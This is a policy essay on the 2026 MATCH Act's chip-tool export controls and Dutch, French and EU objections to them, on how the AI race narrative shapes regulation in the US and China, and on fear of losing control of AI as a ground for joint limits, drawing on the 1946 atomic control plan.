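Members of both American parties introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026. The House bill as introduced had six Republican and five Democratic sponsors (U.S. House of Representatives, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, 2026), and two senators from each party sponsored the companion bill (U.S. Senate, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act*, 2026). Supporters wanted to close a gap between allies' export controls. The Vandenberg Coalition, endorsing the bill in its *STATEMENT*, complained that Dutch and Japanese companies may sell and service tools that American companies may not.

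The original bill had two parts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. One banned the sale of certain "chokepoint" tools, including DUV immersion machines, to anyone in China. The other named five Chinese companies (SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei) and required officials to presume against licences for sales, spare parts and servicing at all their factories. Allies had 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to extend American jurisdiction to their tools, according to FDD Action's *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware* (2026), which endorses the bill.

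The 150-day deadline applied to the Senate version, which allowed a conditional extension of up to 90 days, according to Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee gave allies longer. Its text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), sets out these steps, counted from the day the act becomes law:

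- **Within 90 days**, American agencies identify the tools and the Chinese factories that warrant controls.
- **Within 120 days**, they report to Congress on talks with allies, including any further incentives that allies need.
- **Within 240 days**, they certify that every allied supplier has adopted equivalent controls, or they list those that have not. The Commerce Secretary may extend this deadline once, by up to 60 days, with the agreement of three other departments.
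- **If any ally is on the list**, the Commerce Department imposes American controls on that ally's tools and requires a licence for servicing tools in the listed factories.

An ally would thus have at most 240 days under the Senate version and 300 under the House version. The House text defines the controlled goods so broadly that a foreign manufacturer could hardly avoid the controls by redesigning its products. It covers foreign products with any controlled American content, and products containing chips presumed to be designed or made with American technology. Almost any modern machine contains such chips.

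The U.S. House drafters also planned for allies that might tire of enforcing their controls. If an ally adopts equivalent controls, the agencies may lift the American ones. If they then find that the ally has "materially weakened" its controls, including through the way it grants licences, they have 60 days to reimpose the American controls. Most sanctions laws overlook lax licensing, though American officials would still need to learn what Dutch or Japanese licensing officers were approving. The act would expire after five years. If Congress passed the House version in mid-December 2026, the controls on unaligned allies would start between August and October 2027, and their legal basis would lapse little more than four years later, in December 2031.

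The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved this text by 36 votes to 8 in April, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill* in amuse on X, an opinion newsletter that opposes the act. In *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), the committee presented it as part of a package to keep America ahead in "the AI Arms Race". The justification for the act was therefore fear of losing the race as well as fear of the Chinese military.

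Congress rarely passes such bills on their own, and sponsors often attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that has passed every year for half a century. In July 2026 members of Congress moved to add the MATCH Act and two other chip measures to it (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke 2026) compares the two versions. On 12 November three House committee chairmen called for the final version to include the MATCH Act.

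In early December, congressional leaders agreed to include the MATCH Act in the combined defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, was the last lawmaker whose consent they needed. Negotiators had softened one provision so that companies would need American permission to service restricted tools in China, rather than being banned from doing so. The Act was thus very likely to become law, but by 4 December negotiators had not released the combined bill and Congress had not voted on it.

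Similar bills had stalled for more than a year. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* attributes the change to a scandal at Nvidia in November, which made lawmakers more suspicious that the company had been lax about keeping its chips out of China. The article does not suggest that Chinese AI had suddenly become more dangerous. The scandal raised alarm in Washington that European governments did not share.

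### The Dutch, French and EU objections

The Dutch foreign ministry called the US MATCH Act's reach beyond American territory "unacceptable" and said it preferred to judge licences case by case, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). On 25 November the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that his government was working to stop the bill, which targets China, from passing. He and the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, issued a declaration reaffirming their consultations on export controls.

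France soon sided with the Dutch, as Nieuws.nl's *Frankrijk deelt Nederlandse zorgen over de Match Act* (2026) reported on 28 November. The French trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said that "all European Union instruments remain available" but that Paris would not react impulsively. On 30 November the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said he had told the American trade representative of the EU's "serious concerns". On 2 December the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, in Paris with President Macron, called the bill "extremely unwise", unilateral and "extra-jurisdictional", according to Reuters' *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China* (2026). He planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The Dutch news agency ANP, in Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026), reported that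 Congress would vote around the same time and that the bill had almost no chance of failing while it was part of the defence package.

Chen (2026), in *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’*, collects several of these statements from Reuters and Bloomberg. The article appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in a Western rift, but the statements are consistent with the Dutch reports. Šefčovič said that the EU shared the goal of keeping advanced technology from being misused in ways that threaten common security, and that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed". He accepted the fear of a rival's military AI but did not mention a race for AI supremacy. European officials dispute who should decide on controls and how much technology the danger justifies withholding.

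ASML's sales to China also matter. Chinese customers provided 29.1 percent of its sales in 2025, or €9.52 billion, and the company expected about 20 percent in 2026, according to Chen, who cites ASML's annual report. IO+ gives 33 percent for 2025, but it must be using a different base, because €9.52 billion is 29.1 percent of ASML's total sales of €32.7 billion. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, estimated that a full servicing ban would cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent. That is about €4.7 billion of 2025 sales, several times the $1 billion to $1.5 billion of service revenue usually cited in the debate, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). His estimate may therefore include lost sales of new machines.

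Suppose that the wider Dutch controls prevented a fifth of the harm from Chinese AI. Under the decision rule, the Dutch government would have to expect about €24 billion of harm a year, or roughly 2 percent of national income, to justify giving up €4.7 billion a year in revenue. The €4.7 billion overstates the cost because not all lost revenue is lost income, but it also leaves out Chinese retaliation. A Dutch minister probably would not believe the danger was that large, though a Japanese or Taiwanese minister might think it was larger.

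Dutch objections grew louder while ASML's dependence on China was falling, which suggests that lost sales were not their only cause. Hindustan Times reports that Chinese firms accounted for about 15 percent of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40 percent in 2024. China accounted for 19 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Jetten and Berendsen complained mainly about losing control over a national decision, an objection that does not depend on ASML's sales to China.

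Dutch firms did put commerce first on another occasion. Executives from several Dutch companies agreed to join Sjoerdsma's trade mission to China in July on condition that he not raise human rights or arms sales to Taiwan, according to Xu's *Dutch semiconductor giants join delegation to China as US pushes curbs* (2026). Xu's anonymous source expected the companies to include ASML and the chipmaker NXP.

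The objectors also doubt that the controls would work. Chinese chipmakers bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and by one estimate they now have at least 340. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough for three years of expansion, according to IO+, so a ban on new sales would take years to affect them. A servicing ban would act sooner, because without maintenance the share of usable chips would begin to fall within 12 to 18 months. But Chinese engineers might take the machines apart and copy them. Local suppliers' share of tool sales in China has already risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter.

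American supporters reply that Huawei could not produce its Ascend AI chips without the DUV machines. Only about 40 percent of the chips that Chinese factories make with them are usable, against the usual 80 percent, and one analyst thinks the factories cannot make circuits any smaller with the tools they have. On this view, allied tools are still worth withholding, and the stockpiling shows that controls should have come earlier. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, told a Dutch newspaper that Beijing would use the machines to build its own industry and push ASML out of the market. He also spoke of the two countries' shared security interest, but this warning was about ASML's business.

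### American sales to China and the double standard

The strongest European complaint is that Washington has allowed American chip sales to China while asking the Dutch to forgo their own sales there. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted Nvidia's H20, a chip the company had designed for China to comply with earlier controls. By August it had reversed the decision, reportedly in exchange for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals. It later allowed sales of the H200, a much more capable chip, case by case, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government.

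In the three months to October 2026, Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from selling its less advanced chips to the region, according to Eastland. ASML's sales to China in 2025 averaged a similar amount, about €2.4 billion (roughly $2.6 billion) a quarter. Eastland does not give the number of chips sold. If all the revenue came from H200s at an assumed price of $30,000 each, Nvidia sold about 80,000 of them, but the true number of H200s was probably lower because other models may account for part of the revenue.

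Two members of the European Parliament, Bart Groothuis of the Netherlands and Bernd Lange of Germany, argued that selective enforcement could erode European trust in American leadership on technology, according to IO+. Selective enforcement also affects how much danger the allies see. If American officials, who have the best intelligence on Chinese AI, think it safe to sell H200s, a Dutch official could reasonably conclude that the warnings about DUV machines are exaggerated.

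American officials can defend treating chipmaking tools more strictly than chips, because tools stay useful for longer. Tools matter more if the danger is a Chinese chip industry that no longer needs foreign suppliers. But someone who expects the decisive stage of AI development within two or three years should worry more about chips, because an H200 adds computing power as soon as its buyer installs it. Politicians who invoke the race narrative place the danger in the near future, so they have the weakest grounds for selling H200s.

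By December 2026 the complaint was somewhat weaker. Nvidia said it had stopped selling H200s and told investors to expect no revenue from China. In November the Commerce Department had adopted a rule intended to keep Chinese firms from using large clusters of advanced chips in other countries. The defence package would also restrict American companies. Its AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months, and its Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad. But Trump already opposed selling Blackwells to China, so the AI Overwatch Act would mostly write existing policy into law, and it would not cover the H200.

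American toolmakers also complain of unequal treatment. Applied Materials must obey American controls that its Dutch and Japanese competitors can avoid, yet it and Tokyo Electron both earn a larger share of their revenue from China than ASML does. Each government can therefore cite another member's sales as a reason not to tighten its own controls. French sales to the Soviet Union gave Toshiba a similar justification.

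### Penalties in place of fear

Supporters of pressure on allies can answer that the coalition has never needed its members to fear China equally. In 2019 the Dutch government blocked the first sale of an EUV machine to China under heavy American pressure. According to Amuse on X, American officials also showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment, which may have raised Dutch fear. In 2023 the United States claimed authority over two of ASML's DUV models that Dutch rules did not cover. In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its own licensing to both and took over the decisions from Washington. This did not require the Dutch to become frightened, because they preferred issuing the licences themselves to leaving that to the Americans.

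These precedents suggest that American pressure can bring about new rules, but it is less clear that it produces willing enforcement. Another example, with invented numbers, shows why. Suppose an ally fears harm of 10 from China, and its controls would prevent a fifth of that, a benefit of 2. The controls would cost its firms 5 in lost sales and bring Chinese retaliation costing another 2, so the ally would need side payments of more than 5 to join. If Washington used its own jurisdiction to stop four-fifths of those sales, the ally's controls would cost only 1 in lost sales plus 2 in retaliation, but they would also prevent only a fifth as much harm, a benefit of 0.4. The ally would then need payments of only a little over 2.6, but it would still have no reason of its own to enforce the controls.

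An ally that fears China less than Washington does might prefer to let Washington impose the controls and tell Beijing that it had no choice. Washington would then get the embargo but no help finding smugglers. China has also tried to deter companies from complying. In 2026 it adopted decrees that threaten heavy penalties for foreign firms that break contracts to comply with other countries' sanctions, so ASML could be punished in one country for obeying another.

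The MATCH Act would make the American threat more credible, because officials would have to act once the deadline passed. This fits Martin's finding that governments take a leader seriously when it would suffer for backing down. But amuse on X objects that a fixed deadline and a strict test of equivalence would stop Trump from bargaining. Current law directs the president to seek matching controls from allies only "to the extent possible", which leaves him free to accept a weaker Dutch rule in exchange for something else. The House text of the bill forbids using its waiver to accept controls that lack the same practical effect. A leader that cannot settle for less may get full compliance, or it may provoke a dispute like the one over the Siberian pipeline, when European governments told their firms to ignore American orders.

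Lind and Mastanduno warned in 2025 that allied support for the controls was narrow and fragile, and that it depended on Washington keeping the controls selective and not punishing its partners. The EU now has better means of resisting than European governments had in 1982, including a 2023 regulation that allows it to retaliate against economic coercion, but using that regulation against the United States would take considerable courage while Russia is at war in Ukraine. As long as Europeans need American help against Russia, they will probably comply, under protest, with much of what Washington demands on China.

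## Whether fear of losing the race supports or undermines limits at home

The MATCH Act would give allied governments a deadline to adopt controls designed by Washington. American AI developers faced no such deadline in 2026, although many American politicians described AI as a race the country must not lose. Fear of losing that race can lead Washington both to press its allies for controls and to set no deadline for its own developers.

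### How one fear supports denial and opposes restraint

The harm a government fears from a rival is only a reason for export controls, but it is a reason both for and against limiting the government's own developers, because slowing the industry at home also leaves the rival relatively stronger.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government fears harm of 60 a year from a rival's AI. A domestic safety rule would prevent accidents and misuse worth 12 a year. Complying would cost its firms 4, and the delay would increase the harm from the rival by a tenth, or 6. The government adopts the rule because the benefit of 12 exceeds the combined loss of 10. If its fear doubles to 120, the delay adds 12 to the harm instead of 6, the combined loss rises to 16, and the government drops the rule. Export controls that halve the harm from the rival now bring a benefit of 60 instead of 30, at an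 unchanged cost of 10, so the government tightens limits on its rival while loosening its own.

If the rival accepted the same safety rule and kept to it, the government's firms would lose no ground and the rule would cost only 4. Fear would still matter if the government suspected the rival of cheating. A government that thought the rival had an even chance of cheating would count half the cost of delay, or 3 at the lower level of fear and 6 at the higher. The rule would pass in both cases, and the more frightened government would refuse it only if it put the chance of cheating above two in three. Mutual restraint can therefore survive intense fear of a rival if each side can check what the other is doing.

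*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, describes both the American and Chinese governments resisting limits on AI for fear of losing ground to the other. Washington has rejected a global pause and strict caps on the most advanced models, arguing that authoritarian competitors would ignore them, and prefers chip controls and voluntary pacts with allies. Beijing endorses general principles of responsible AI but warns against any framework that might hold back China's progress. American politicians use the same argument against domestic rules. Senator Ted Cruz announced a 2025 hearing by contrasting faster innovation with "European-style regulations". That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, whose supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China. Despite this warning, the ban did not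 become law.

### Whether deregulation brings lasting security

Abiri calls the doctrine behind these positions the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters hold that each month gained by moving faster adds more to national security than oversight could, so a state should win the race first and regulate afterwards. He argues that this makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and the security gained by leading exceeds the new dangers of hasty deployment.

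His evidence against a lasting lead comes largely from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of competing models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. During 2024 the American lead fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 24.3 points to 1.6 on MATH, a mathematics test. Yet the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

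Abiri thinks falling costs, openly released models, theft and researchers who change employers all help followers catch up. Training a model to the level of OpenAI's GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending about $6 million to train a model comparable to an American one that had cost roughly $100 million, though DeepSeek's full development costs were probably much higher.

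The test scores exaggerate the convergence. By the end of 2024 the best models were approaching full marks on MMLU and MATH, which narrows any gap, and Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer rather than how capable the models are. The figures also stop in February 2025, so they cannot show how far apart the two countries' models were late in 2026. Most importantly, they describe a period in which people did most of the research. Those who fear losing the race worry that if AI systems come to do much of the work of improving AI, a lead of a few months could grow instead of shrinking. Abiri's data cannot rule this out. They do weaken the case for sacrificing safety to gain a lead in ordinary commercial models. They also weaken the case for denying a rival advanced chips, since the gap closed while the chip controls of October 2022 were in force.

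Abiri's evidence on whether rules slow developers comes mostly from other industries. Britain's financial regulator cut the average time to authorisation by 40 percent with a "sandbox" in which firms could test new products under supervision. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress set the regulator deadlines and gave it more resources. Both examples compare one form of regulation with a better one, so they support Abiri's view that the design of rules matters a great deal, but they do not show that a reviewed product reaches the market as soon as an unreviewed one.

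China offers more direct evidence. Since 2023 its government has required security assessments of generative AI services offered to the public. Baidu had to delay ERNIE Bot for about six months while regulators assessed it, but later models cleared the process within weeks once the paperwork was standardized. A six-month delay would use up much of a lead measured in months. But Chinese firms narrowed the gap while subject to these rules, so regulation evidently did not prevent them from catching up.

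Abiri's last objection is that unregulated development is itself dangerous. He expects cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation first, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually systems that nobody can control. The rival can also steal from laboratories with weak security. This is a persuasive reason to regulate, but the diffusion he describes limits what one country can achieve alone. If capabilities spread within months, a rule that stops American models from helping to design a pathogen protects Americans only until a comparable foreign model appears without the safeguard. Fast diffusion therefore makes racing less rewarding and limits in a single country less effective, which strengthens the case for limits that bind both countries.

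### Who promotes the race narrative

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim traced the AI race narrative through lobbying, advertising and official documents in *When the chips are down* (2026). Liu presents their argument in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. They date American fears of losing the race to 2017, when China's government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

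Defence contractors had a similar interest. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, warned a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The day after President Trump's inauguration in 2025, Wang told him in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War".

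Other companies used the race to resist regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". The following year the firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that it said would help China. *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, from the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, notes that Altman told Congress regulation was "essential" and was lobbying against a minor safety provision fifteen months later. The institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* adds that the race narrative brings American companies the backing of their own government and potentially of others.

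These interests do not make the narrative false, and its critics have interests too. As Liu discloses, Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. The foundation also funded CSET and RAND, two research organisations that Liu names among the influences on the Biden administration's China policy. Companies would have opposed costly rules even if China had no AI industry. The narrative probably makes their opposition more effective, but it is hard to tell how much regulation the United States would have had without it.

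American companies and officials also disagree about what winning the race means, which matters for a coalition that enforces chip controls. The Biden administration came to think that the first country to reach AGI might gain lasting dominance, so it tried to deny China the chips needed to develop it. The AI company Anthropic has supported this approach. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued that America would win if the world ran on American technology, which favors selling chips widely. Nvidia called export controls "misguided" and said America would win by sharing its technology. Fear of losing therefore supports chip controls only among people who think the race is to reach AGI first, and allied governments asked to forgo sales have heard American officials argue both for restricting chips and for selling them widely.

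### Whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has gone further and called the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The best evidence for this claim is that Chinese government plans give little attention to such a goal. The AI+ Initiative, the government's most comprehensive AI plan, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through the country's industries, stimulate the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI.

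Government spending and industrial policy fit this reading. China's government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led attempt at AGI would probably require. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, but Zhipu had raised only about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some leading Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and think an intelligent machine would need a body that can act on the physical world.

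Abiri interprets Chinese statements more pessimistically. President Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies", and in 2025 he called AI a strategic technology and urged them to master advanced chips. In 2023, regulators dropped a draft requirement for blanket advance licensing of generative AI services, apparently to help developers move faster, but kept the security assessments and the rules on political content. Abiri acknowledges that the Chinese government debates policy behind closed doors, so the evidence about its intentions is circumstantial.

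The Chinese government is clearly competing for industrial leadership, but it is much less clear whether it also wants to reach superintelligence first. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, explains that betting everything on computing power makes little sense for laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less capital. The government's present restraint could therefore be a choice or a result of American chip controls, and a larger supply of chips would help show which.

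American fear could also bring about the race. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its 2025 AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Chinese advocates of guardrails faced the same objection as their American counterparts, that a limit at home helps the other side. Critics of the race narrative have also begun to organise. In June 2026 the University of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy published a collection of their essays, *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*.

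### Military AI and the refusal to sign

When governments fear a rival's weapons, rather than coming second, both sides can gain from the same restriction. Rendall and colleagues worry that AI will leave commanders less time to decide in a crisis, and that a weaker nuclear power might let a machine decide whether to launch. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating part of that decision. AI capabilities are also harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could each overestimate their own strength. One could also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had compromised its systems. Each side has an interest in preventing such mistakes by the other.

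China has presented itself as a supporter of limits. In July 2023 its ambassador told the UN Security Council that military AI could change the form of warfare, and urged states to oppose its use "to seek military hegemony". In the same speech he accused an unnamed developed country of obstructing other countries' technological development, an obvious reference to American chip controls.

Governments have discussed possible limits in the UN General Assembly and at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The UN votes below concern autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. UN votes are listed in the order for, against, abstaining.

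| Date | Text | Support | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | REAIM, The Hague: call to action | More than 50 states | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| December 2023 | UN resolution 78/241, requesting a report on autonomous weapons | 152–4, 11 abstentions | For | Abstained | Against |
| September 2024 | REAIM, Seoul: blueprint for action | More than 60 states | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
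| December 2024 | UN resolution 79/62, arranging consultations in New York | 166–3, 15 abstentions | For | Abstained | Against |
| November 2025 | UN committee vote on preparing for an agreement | 156–5, 8 abstentions | Against | Abstained | Against |
| February 2026 | REAIM, A Coruña: pathways to action | 45 states by July | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The figures for the first two summits come from RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore. Press reports in 2023 listed China among the supporters of the Hague text, but a later Reuters report, published in Dawn as *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, omits China.

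Only 35 of the 85 countries at the A Coruña summit signed its declaration on military AI at the time. The *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's foreign ministry, later listed 45 endorsements, still fewer than at either earlier summit. Its twenty principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, testing, and sharing information about national oversight where security allowed. The declaration was not legally binding, but the United States and China declined to endorse it. China's delegate nevertheless promised to deepen cooperation on governing military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

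Two weeks later both governments joined 84 other countries in endorsing a declaration in New Delhi that called for secure and trustworthy AI. The declaration contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The two governments were thus willing to sign general statements about AI but not voluntary principles about their own weapons.

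The American position changed most between 2024 and 2026. The Biden administration had supported two UN resolutions and two summit texts. After Trump returned to office, the United States voted with Russia at the UN and declined to sign the summit text in Spain. China continued to abstain at the UN. The change of government therefore seems a better explanation for the American reversal than a new threat from Chinese weapons.

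Some governments hesitated for other reasons. Delegates at A Coruña told Reuters that uncertainty about relations between the United States and Europe had made some countries reluctant to sign (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). Ukraine and South Korea both endorsed the text despite bordering an enemy, but they gave up little, because the principles were voluntary and neither country leads in the most advanced AI.

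### Security at home and the use of a lead

Fear of losing can also strengthen the case for some rules at home. A rival that steals a finished model catches up at once without paying for the research, so a frightened government has reason to make its laboratories guard their models. It also has reason to test what new models can do for hackers or weapons designers, because an adversary may soon have the same capabilities. In 2025 Anthropic urged the American government to develop the ability to assess any powerful AI system quickly. OpenAI proposed a national security partnership with the government, but wanted it to be voluntary and warned against burdensome state laws.

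In the invented example, the government abandons a safety rule because the delay it causes strengthens a rival. Locks, background checks and tests that run alongside development cause little delay, so a government could keep them no matter how frightened it became. It would first abandon a rule that required developers to stop if a test went badly.

Secrecy is harder to judge because keeping research unpublished restricts a country's own scientists and may deny ideas to a rival, but also hides from that rival whether the country is obeying an agreement. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age, several of which examine attempts to keep atomic research secret. Katja Grace found that the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempts before the bomb existed had limited or ambiguous success. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy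 can damage an organisation's own deliberation and the trust that cooperation needs.

Aschenbrenner defends racing by claiming that a lead gives a country time to work on safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argued for staying ahead, telling Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would hand the technology's power to adversaries with different values. A formal model that Hatz describes offers some support for Aschenbrenner's claim, because the danger in it is particularly high when competitors are closely matched. A country that is well ahead can slow down with less fear that its rival will overtake it.

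The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that a country's lead in AI would last. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its extreme security, and Ord concludes that key ideas from an equally secretive AI project would leak at a similar rate. Rivals would then be close behind, leaving little time for safety research. He therefore rejects plans that postpone this research until just before powerful AI arrives. A country could still try to keep its lead while doing the research now.

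Rendall and colleagues doubt that the American government would give up any of a lead in AI for the sake of safety, and its record supports them. They point out that in early 2025 the administration's cost-cutting department targeted all probationary federal employees for dismissal, a group that included most of those working on AI. The fear of a rival that justifies seeking a lead also makes it hard to give any of that lead up. In 2025 American officials responded to DeepSeek's success with calls for less regulation, and they would probably have thought a comfortable lead equally worth protecting.

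### Brakes and the White House accord

In September 2026 Amodei called for slower progress in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Altman agreed with the general aim and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Both men had cited the danger from China to oppose restrictions, so their change of emphasis weakened the claim that the whole industry wanted to race without limits.

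President Trump did not accept the argument. He wrote that the United States was "leading China, and all others" and said a smart president was all the country needed to rein in AI, according to a New York Times report that Rendall and colleagues cite. On 26 September he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026).

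Three days later Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that each company would have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord was voluntary and nobody could enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, 2026).

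The accord's measures would slow a company only slightly, so even a government determined to stay ahead could accept them. An auditor could report a dangerous model but had no legal power under the accord to stop its release. A company's willingness to hold back would then depend partly on what it expected its competitors to do, and Chinese laboratories had not signed any such agreement.

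## Fear of losing control of AI as a ground for joint limits

An AI system that nobody could stop would endanger Americans no matter where it was built. A government that fears losing control of AI therefore gains little from leading its rival, or from slowing the rival while its own laboratories continue. This fear gives the United States and China a stronger reason to limit development together than the fear of coming second does, but it has not yet produced a binding agreement between them.

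### Fear of the technology and fear of a careless rival

People who worry about losing control of AI may think that no developer knows how to control a sufficiently capable system, or they may think that their own developers would manage it but a careless rival would not. These two beliefs lead to different policies even when the fear is equally strong.

Suppose a government sees a 12 percent chance of disaster from AI systems that escape control (the numbers here are invented). If it attributes 11 percentage points of that risk to its rival's developers and 1 to its own, export controls that halve the rival's share would cut the risk by 5.5 points, while stopping its own developers would cut it by 1. If it attributes 6 points to each, the same controls would cut the risk by 3 points, and stopping its own developers would cut it by 6. The government has a strong reason to limit itself only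 in the second case.

Fear of a careless rival is hard to separate in practice from fear of losing the AI race, because both give a government a reason to develop advanced AI first. Fear of a careless rival can still support an agreement, since a government that distrusts its rival's laboratories would want inspectors in them, though it will see less need for inspectors in its own.

Rendall and colleagues think loss of control of AI could be far worse than the other dangers they associate with racing, which are losing the race and provoking a war. If they are also right that only Washington is promoting such a race, the US government could remove much of the danger by changing its policy, without waiting for a treaty.

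### Sears on why great powers put the nation first

In his 2023 dissertation, the political scientist Nathan Sears asked why states keep failing to take extraordinary action against threats to human survival. He explained this as a failure of macrosecuritization. A national government can declare an emergency and act on it, but no world authority can do so for humanity. The great powers therefore decide among themselves whether to act.

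*Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a tribute that reproduces the abstracts of his work, sets out the theory. A narrative of "humanity securitization" presents a technology as a danger to everybody and calls for common measures. A narrative of "national securitization" presents the danger as an enemy, and makes national power the remedy. When the great powers adopt the national narrative, their fear of one another outweighs their fear of the technology, and macrosecuritization fails. Sears names three things that decide which narrative wins:

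- how stable the distribution of power among states is;
- how powerful the people and organisations promoting each narrative at home are, and what they stand to gain;
- what political leaders themselves believe about the threat.

He studied the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972) and AI since 2014. The atomic case is the closest parallel to a proposal for joint limits on AI, because one country was ahead, its main rival was trying to catch up, and leading scientists warned that a race would end in disaster.

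### The atomic control plan of 1946

In March 1946 a group of American advisers led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own or manage the world's uranium mines and every plant able to produce material for a bomb. Nations could run harmless research reactors under licence. The advisers did not trust inspection alone, because a nation could switch a civilian power plant to making weapons. If only the authority could lawfully operate such plants, any plant run by a nation would be an obvious violation. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so no state could gain a monopoly by seizing those on its territory.

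Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June. "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead," he began. He had added penalties for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. A treaty would ban atomic weapons and require all existing bombs, which only the United States had, to be destroyed within three months.

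While the delegates argued, the American navy tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, and in August Congress passed a law that barred sharing atomic secrets, even with Britain. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, and it went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

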